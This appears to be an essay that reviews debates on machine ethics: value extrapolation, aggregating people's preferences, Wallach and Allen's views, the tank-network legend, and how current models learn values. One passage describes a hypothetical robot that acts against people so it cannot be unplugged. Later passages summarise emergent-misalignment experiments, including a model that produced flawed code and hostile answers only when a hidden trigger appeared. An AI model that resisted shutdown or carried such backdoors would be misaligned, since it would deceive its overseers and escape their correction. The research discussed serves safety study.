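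Muehlhauser and Helm see several advantages in extrapolating values. A machine with extrapolated values would not lock in the morality of the time when it was switched on, as it might have done in an age that accepted slavery. Reflection might remove contradictions within each person's preferences. It might also simplify values, as people discard accidents of evolution and culture. For example, people who could choose their own preferences might no longer want ice cream regularly. Reflection might also make different people's values more alike. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires might converge to some degree.

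Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, explains why the approach is attractive to a programmer. A designer could never finish writing down human values one by one, but can define what it is for any creature to have a preference, make fulfilling preferences the goal, and let the machine work out the individual values. Oesterheld counts both CEV and Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal as examples of this approach. A common objection to machines with a fixed ethics is that following it strictly would lead to something nobody wants. Oesterheld replies that a machine that fulfils preferences won't bring about such an outcome.

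### Would it pass the superoptimizer test?

Oesterheld's answer doesn't adequately address the machine in the chapter, which satisfies desires most easily by rewiring people to want less. Extrapolation handles this case better. If the machine's goal depends on what people as they are now would want after reflection, changing their brains doesn't change the goal, and few people would choose on reflection to lie on the ground for ever. Extrapolation also allows for desires that people acquire later, since their extrapolated wishes can include a wish to keep changing.

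Defining reflection raises the same danger. Mary can become consistent by losing her desire for cake or by losing her wish to be rid of that desire. Muehlhauser and Helm seem to favour the second-order wish, but it may be as accidental as the craving if, for instance, she picked it up from diet advertisements. She might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she meets facts and arguments. If the code leaves the order open, a machine that scores points for satisfied values would score higher by picking an order that leads to values that are easy to satisfy. A designer can prevent this by fixing the whole procedure beforehand, but must then get it right the first time.

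Extrapolation replaces the problem of specifying values with that of specifying good reflection, which may well be easier, since one procedure could serve for millions of values. But Muehlhauser and Helm never test their own proposal as they test others. Instead, they list open questions: which algorithm should do the extrapolating, whose values it should use, whether extrapolation leads to a single result, whether a computer can carry it out, whether it can do so without unacceptable harm, and whether the machine would keep the values as it improved itself. They also ask how well an imperfect extrapolation would preserve our values, and single out the phrase about growing up together as especially vulnerable.

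Muehlhauser and Helm cite a well-known attack on full-information theories, a 1994 article in which David Sobel argued that the idealised adviser these theories require may be impossible. To judge which life is best for Mary, an idealised Mary has to know what each life is like from the inside. But experiencing some lives from the inside requires not knowing the others. A person who grows up in an Amish community without knowing the alternatives experiences that life in a way that somebody who has already tried a hundred others cannot. One could let the adviser live each life, erase the memory each time and restore all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to trust the judgment of someone who had been through that. A machine might avoid the difficulty by predicting how Mary would react to each life separately. It would then need a rule for combining the reactions, but the idealised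 Mary who was supposed to supply that rule would no longer be part of the method.

The claim that reflection simplifies values is also doubtful. Removing contradictions makes a set of values more consistent but not necessarily simpler, and learning often adds new values. Someone who studies music, for example, usually ends up caring about more kinds of music. Simpler values would be easier to program, but they are not clearly better in other ways. The ice cream example suggests a future without ice cream, which many people would count as a loss.

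### A hidden utility function

The chapter's most concrete suggestion concerns a single person's preferences. Economists have long tried to infer a person's utility function from their choices, and have failed because choices are inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the inconsistency may come from competition between the brain's valuation systems. One of these, the model-based system, might contain a consistent utility function that habit often overrides. If so, researchers could try to read the function directly from that system.

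Suppose Mary has salad at seven lunches and cake at three. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published an algorithm that treats inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. It would conclude that Mary prefers salad and that her cake choices are random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm want to explain such choices. If Mary bought all three cakes at a café where she has bought cake for years, a model of habit could predict those purchases, and researchers could set them aside when estimating what she values. Muehlhauser and Helm call this only a preliminary step.

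The proposal is a sensible research idea, but it depends on the model-based system being consistent, and the chapter gives no direct evidence for that. The shifting reference points the chapter reports could make goal-directed valuations inconsistent too. The problem with Daw's game also shows how easily researchers can mistake planning based on a false belief for habit.

Even a perfect reading might give the wrong values. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the habit system as "blind" and "stupid" and expect people to endorse the model-based system on reflection. But a model-based system can plan well for any goal. Anthony the sociopath may pursue his selfish goals with great foresight, in which case his model-based system would contain exactly the values he wishes he didn't have.

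### Combining many people's values

Whether or not people's values are extrapolated, they have to be combined into one goal. Muehlhauser and Helm address this in a footnote on Arrow's theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy all of a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this is a severe problem only for ordinal preferences, which rank options without measuring how strongly a person prefers one to another. Cardinal preferences include that strength, and neuroscientists have found that the brain encodes preferences cardinally.

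Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for cardinal utilities if they can't be compared between people. A person's cardinal scale has no natural unit, just as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose person A gives option x a utility of 10 and option y 0, while person B gives x 0 and y 4. The sum is 10 for x and 4 for y, so x wins. Multiplying B's numbers by three doesn't change the preferences they describe, but y now has 12 and wins.

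We can measure a neuron's firing rate in spikes per second, but that doesn't establish that a spike in A's brain stands for as much value as a spike in B's. That equivalence is a moral assumption, or at least a further theory. Earlier in the chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing utilities between people as a difficulty for consequentialist machines, which makes the footnote more surprising.

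The problem would disappear if everyone's extrapolated values were the same, but the example of Johnny and Abir gives little reason to expect that. Their desires move closer only because the example assumes that both religions are false. Better information removes only the disagreements that rest on mistakes. Two runners who each want to win the same race can know every fact about it and still want different results. Sobel argued in 1999 against the view that fully rational people would come to desire the same things, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite his paper where they ask how far values would converge. CEV relies on agreement, so it gives less guidance the less people's values converge. The remaining differences may matter a great deal because, according to the chapter, a superoptimizer with slightly wrong values can produce a terrible world.

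Jordi Vallverdú (2012), in his reply to *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, doubts that there are any values for people to converge on. He accepts the term "superoptimizer" but rejects everything the chapter says about ethics. In his view, every community has its own moral code, built on basic concepts that reason can't settle, so ethics stands on the "shifting sands of prejudices and opinions". He thinks people could compile a minimal set of shared rules from statistics, or invent a new ethics for machines, but could never discover the true values. Muehlhauser and Helm don't claim to have found true values, so his argument is a stronger objection to their proposal when read as a prediction. If reason can't settle people's deepest moral concepts, more knowledge and faster thinking will leave their disagreements largely in place.

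Vallverdú also objects that the chapter ignores the body. He argues that feelings depend on the kind of body a creature has, so machines with different bodies and minds will have an ethics of their own. That conclusion doesn't follow for a machine whose designers have fixed its utility function. The point about bodies is a better objection to extrapolating human values. If Mary's values depend on hunger, tiredness and fear of death, a version of her that thinks a thousand times faster and never eats may no longer be a good guide to what Mary wants.

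## Wallach and Allen on the singularity and on machines that learn ethics

Like Vallverdú, Wallach and Allen thought bodies matter to ethics. In *Moral Machines* (2009) they discussed what people bring to a moral decision besides reasoning, including emotions, empathy, a sense of what others are thinking, and life in a body among other people, none of which a robot has unless somebody builds it in.

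They also distinguished machines by how much moral judgment they exercise. A machine with "operational morality" does what its designers decided in advance for situations they foresaw, while one with "functional morality" has to assess new situations for itself. Full moral agency and superhuman intelligence are further off. In a 2018 talk, Wallach said he tries to play down these possibilities because engineers have many thresholds to cross first and the speculation distracts people from present problems.

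### The singularity as speculation

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, a December 2011 essay for the *New York Times*, Allen called himself sceptical about the singularity. He thought many believers in it assume a lot, including that intelligence is fundamentally computation. He also thought Friendly AI would take considerable scientific progress on several fronts. Even machines that merely follow moral principles seemed a remote prospect to him. He still wanted people to think hard about machine morality, because simulations of intelligent agents were getting better and would control more and more of the machines around us. His example was Siri, then Apple's new voice assistant.

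Allen and Wallach argued the point at more length in 2012 in *Natural Born Cooperators*, a reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. They begin with his claim that machines with the computing power of the human brain will soon be cheap and common, and answer that nobody knows how much computing power the brain has. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its genome encodes at least 80 potassium channels and perhaps a thousand receptors of unknown function. Biologists therefore can't say how many computations per second even a worm performs.

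Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, had already argued that exponential growth makes such errors unimportant. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand delays the singularity by about ten doublings, or fifteen years. Allen and Wallach reply that raw computing power has no direct relationship to intelligence, which depends on how the parts are arranged. They say that IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacked the basic adaptive intelligence of a squirrel. They add that Watson could do many things no squirrel can, but that the same is true of a tractor.

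Omohundro also argued that competition pushes agents towards full rationality, since others can exploit irrational behaviour. For example, he thought a rational chess-playing robot whose utility function covered only chess would act like a sociopath. Allen and Wallach consider this bad science, because even bacteria cooperate and simple rules of thumb may serve an animal better than laborious optimisation. They accuse Omohundro of what Yudkowsky calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is predicting what a machine will do without considering its motive.

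That accusation is unfair, because Omohundro does give the robot a motive. It can't win games after someone unplugs it. Allen and Wallach have a better point when they doubt that antisocial behaviour would maximise the robot's expected utility. A robot that depends on people for electricity and opponents may do best by getting along with them. But this is reassuring only as long as the robot needs people, and Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer doesn't need them.

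Writing on his own, Allen replied to Yudkowsky's chapter. He complained that it offered no method, and compared its warnings about philosophical and technical failure to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. In his view, engineers start with an existing design as well as a target, and repeatedly change and test that design, so the risks depend on how a machine is developed. A superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one developed from military robots, and a machine that reasons from explicit rules might fail differently from one that learns. Yudkowsky had asked his readers to "flash forward" to a superintelligent machine, which skips the development process that Allen wanted to know about.

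In a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012), Wallach and Allen answered the complaint that *Moral Machines* had neglected Friendly AI. They described two communities that both wanted safe machines but had different expectations for the next twenty to fifty years. They thought a method for keeping an advanced AI's goals stable would be obviously valuable for artificial moral agents if Yudkowsky found one, but they didn't know whether anyone would, or what else engineers would have to invent first. They likewise thought machine learning could help machines acquire moral skills but was too undeveloped for anyone to do more than speculate about its uses. They saw a growing number of projects that could bring the two communities together, and they encouraged this.

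### From value alignment to virtue

Some collaboration followed, mostly because AI researchers had begun to worry. In the mid-2010s the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought 89 people together to discuss AI. Wallach recalls in the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024) that three or four of them were actively involved in ethics.

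Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was by then talking about "value alignment". In his first version of the idea, machines would learn human values by observing what people do. Wallach heard the term and told him that it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics, but Russell didn't know what he meant. The two then organised three workshops for AI researchers, philosophers and engineers, with money that Elon Musk had given the institute. Wallach thinks that value alignment still pushed the philosophers aside for a while, until people with practical alignment projects found that they needed ethics.

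Wallach's main criticism of value alignment is in *Moral machines*, a chapter he wrote with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh (Wallach and Vallor 2020). They object to the field's vocabulary of utility functions, system goals and agent preferences, because none of these concepts is ethical in itself. They argue that people can be sure of human-level and superintelligent systems only if the systems embody something like virtue or moral character. This is a considerable change of subject for Wallach, who had treated superintelligence as a distraction.

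Muehlhauser and Helm could accept the complaint about vocabulary, since a function that counts paperclips is as much a utility function as any other. They had kept virtue theories on their list of theories to test. Designing a virtuous machine avoids the problems of maximising one quantity, but the designer still has to find out whether the machine is virtuous or has only behaved well so far.

Allen and Wallach were unimpressed by Delphi, the first serious attempt at a machine that makes moral judgments. The Allen Institute for AI trained this neural network on people's moral verdicts, and users could type in a situation and receive a verdict. In the Carnegie Council's May 2022 podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen said that the project had disturbed him a little. He had already published a critique of it with his colleague Brett Karlan. He also told the University of Pittsburgh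 that people were too credulous about AI.

By 2024 Wallach was calling himself a "friendly skeptic" about artificial general intelligence. In Byford and Wallach's podcast *An ethos for the future* (2024), he said he was surprised by how much apparent intelligence comes out of systems that only play with language, but he still doubted that computation can reproduce everything a mind does. He worried less about superintelligence than about people who overestimate a system and let it make critical decisions. The same month, he told the Carnegie Council that language models gave "pretty mixed" results on basic ethical decisions that a high-school student can make, and that a person should review them. By August 2025 Allen was discussing whether AI might one day surpass humans in moral reasoning, a topic of the interview *Colin Allen* (2025).

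### Rules, cases or both

Wallach and Allen favour combining top-down and bottom-up methods. Wallach's example of an everyday problem is a care robot that brings an elderly person medicine several times a day and must decide what to do when the person refuses it. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson had tackled this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For the top-down part, they gave it duties to do good, prevent harm and respect the patient's choices. The bottom-up part was a learning program that used cases on which ethicists agreed to work out when one duty outweighs another.

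Allen nearly gave up general principles altogether in an exchange with Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher known for moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may not do so in another. Dancy told Allen that machines should not be asked to follow principles. A jury can tell whether someone was negligent without any general test for negligence. Dancy wanted machines that respond to situations as wise people would, and he thought neural networks might learn this from cases, much as children do. Engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another, which no human teacher can do.

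Allen agreed with most of this. He suggested that ethical theories are mainly useful for pointing out features to check, such as welfare or respect for others, and that their principles are rules of thumb, with no higher principle to decide between them when they conflict. But he rejected the claim that people don't know at all how to build machines with subtle judgment, and he wanted a detailed case about the risks before giving up on more limited machines.

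The superoptimizer test doesn't apply in the usual way to a machine of this kind, because a rule of thumb isn't something to maximise. The machine's behaviour depends on the judgment it has learned, which Muehlhauser and Helm don't trust for two reasons. The training cases may share an accidental pattern, so that the machine learns the wrong principle and nobody notices. A superintelligent machine will also create situations too new for any set of cases to have prepared it.

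Danaher turns this into a short argument in the second part of his IEET essay:

1. If a superintelligent AI learns the wrong values or rules from its original cases, or faces cases very unlike them, the consequences will be unintended, unpredictable and potentially disastrous.
2. It is likely, or at least quite possible, that the AI will learn the wrong values or rules, or will bring about situations very unlike the original cases.
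3. Therefore, even if an AI learns its morality case by case, unintended and unpredictable consequences are likely.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because if the failures in the second premise are only "quite possible", so are the consequences. Danaher points out that the argument relies on general uncertainty, whereas the attack on moral theories described particular bad outcomes. He also says he doesn't know enough about machine learning to judge whether engineers could overcome the problem.

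### The tank story

Muehlhauser and Helm's only example of a machine learning the wrong thing is the story of the army's neural network, which they quote from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The story is almost certainly a legend. Participants in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong discussion, traced it to a 1992 paper. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* adds that Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage twice, and that in one version he called the story a "legend" and gave no source.

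In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen collects contradictory versions of the story from several decades. In some, the network is supposed to distinguish tanks from forest. In others, it is supposed to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. Depending on the version, it learns to detect the weather, the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. Even within *Singularity Hypotheses*, the tanks appear on cloudy days in Yudkowsky's chapter and on sunny days in Muehlhauser and Helm's.

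Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had put their photographs together in a way that avoided the problem.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a better example. A friend of his in Italy had trained a machine to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one corner of the page was enough to tell them apart, because one set ended in whole notes and the other usually in quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine was using this difference. Branwen accepts that such failures happen but thinks the tank story exaggerates them.

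The story is false, but this weakens the argument only slightly. Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion from it, that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe", is harder to defend, because most of their chapter explains why people can't write their values down explicitly.

One can make their position consistent by separating the procedure from the values. In value extrapolation, designers would spell out only the procedure, and the machine would learn the values. This combines top-down and bottom-up approaches, so the two sides were closer than they seem. I. J. Good had gone further in 1982. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm quote his idea of giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it formulate general theories from them.

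### How present models learn values

Good's suggestion resembles what AI companies now do. They first train a network to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which includes many moral arguments and judgments. Then they train it on examples of good answers and on feedback from people or other models, who compare possible answers so that training can make the preferred kind more likely. The philosopher Peter Railton has recommended that AI learn morality as people used to think babies do, by noticing how others respond and adapting. According to a *Review Essay* (2025) on the ethics of AI, the training of current models arguably follows his advice already.

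Anthropic also uses a written document to train its model Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This is fairly close to the hybrid that Wallach and Allen wanted, and its emphasis on reasons and judgment would suit Allen's view of principles. Claude learns from the text as it learns from everything else in training, and could learn something other than what the text says, so the document is not an explicit goal system in Muehlhauser and Helm's sense.

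Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this danger in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the enslavement of humans by AI or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate after the training was about 6%.

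Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The flaws themselves therefore did not cause the first model's misalignment. It seems to have learned from the secrecy that it was the sort of assistant that harms people. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote flawed code and gave misaligned answers only when a certain trigger appeared in the request, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

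Later studies made the effect both stronger and easier to undo. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and similar data, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", largely controls the behaviour. They could restore a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples.

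These results support Muehlhauser and Helm's first reason better than the tank story does. The model learned a principle that its training examples did not state and applied it far outside them. But Dreyfus had concluded that a network must share our common sense to generalise as we do, and this model generalised in a rather human way. It treated hidden sabotage as a sign of bad character and a teaching example as harmless. The same ability could help good training spread to new situations. Nobody has been able to test whether it would spread as far as the situations a superintelligent machine might create.

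Yudkowsky and Soares now put the failure of training at the centre of their case. In their 2025 book they write that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that you don't get what you train for. In one of their examples, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. An AI's drives could diverge from its training in the same way.

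The emergent misalignment experiments show that training can give a model traits its designers didn't intend. They are weaker evidence that it produces strange, inhuman drives, since the misaligned models behave like familiar human villains. Yudkowsky and Soares have also dropped the old remedy of writing explicit goals into an AI, because nobody knows how to do that with a network of this kind. They now call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

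### Forecasts from 2011 and 2012

Allen's forecast looks wrong now, since machines that can apply moral principles to ordinary cases, and explain them, arrived within about a dozen years of his essay. The comparison with the squirrel is also out of date, at least for intellectual work, because AI systems now do expert-level mathematics and programming. In 2012 Wallach and Allen called the uses of advanced machine learning speculative, but a large industry now depends on them. In 2024 Wallach still thought problems with generative AI were pushing general intelligence further away again, but progress since then has brought it closer.

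Wallach and Allen were half right about computing power. It produces nothing by itself, and researchers also needed new network designs and training methods. But in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its size, its data and the computation used in training. Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware was better justified than Wallach and Allen allowed, though he had no theory of why it would work.

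The Friendly AI side also misjudged how engineers would build advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a machine with a utility function. Yudkowsky's chapter compared early hopes for neural networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. Backpropagation adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Allen answered that a warning against relying on it was "hardly news", but today's leading models all depend on it. Allen was right to ask which route engineers would take, because the answer changed the problem from writing goals down to finding out what a trained network has learned. The stable goal systems that he and Wallach hoped Yudkowsky might supply still don't exist.
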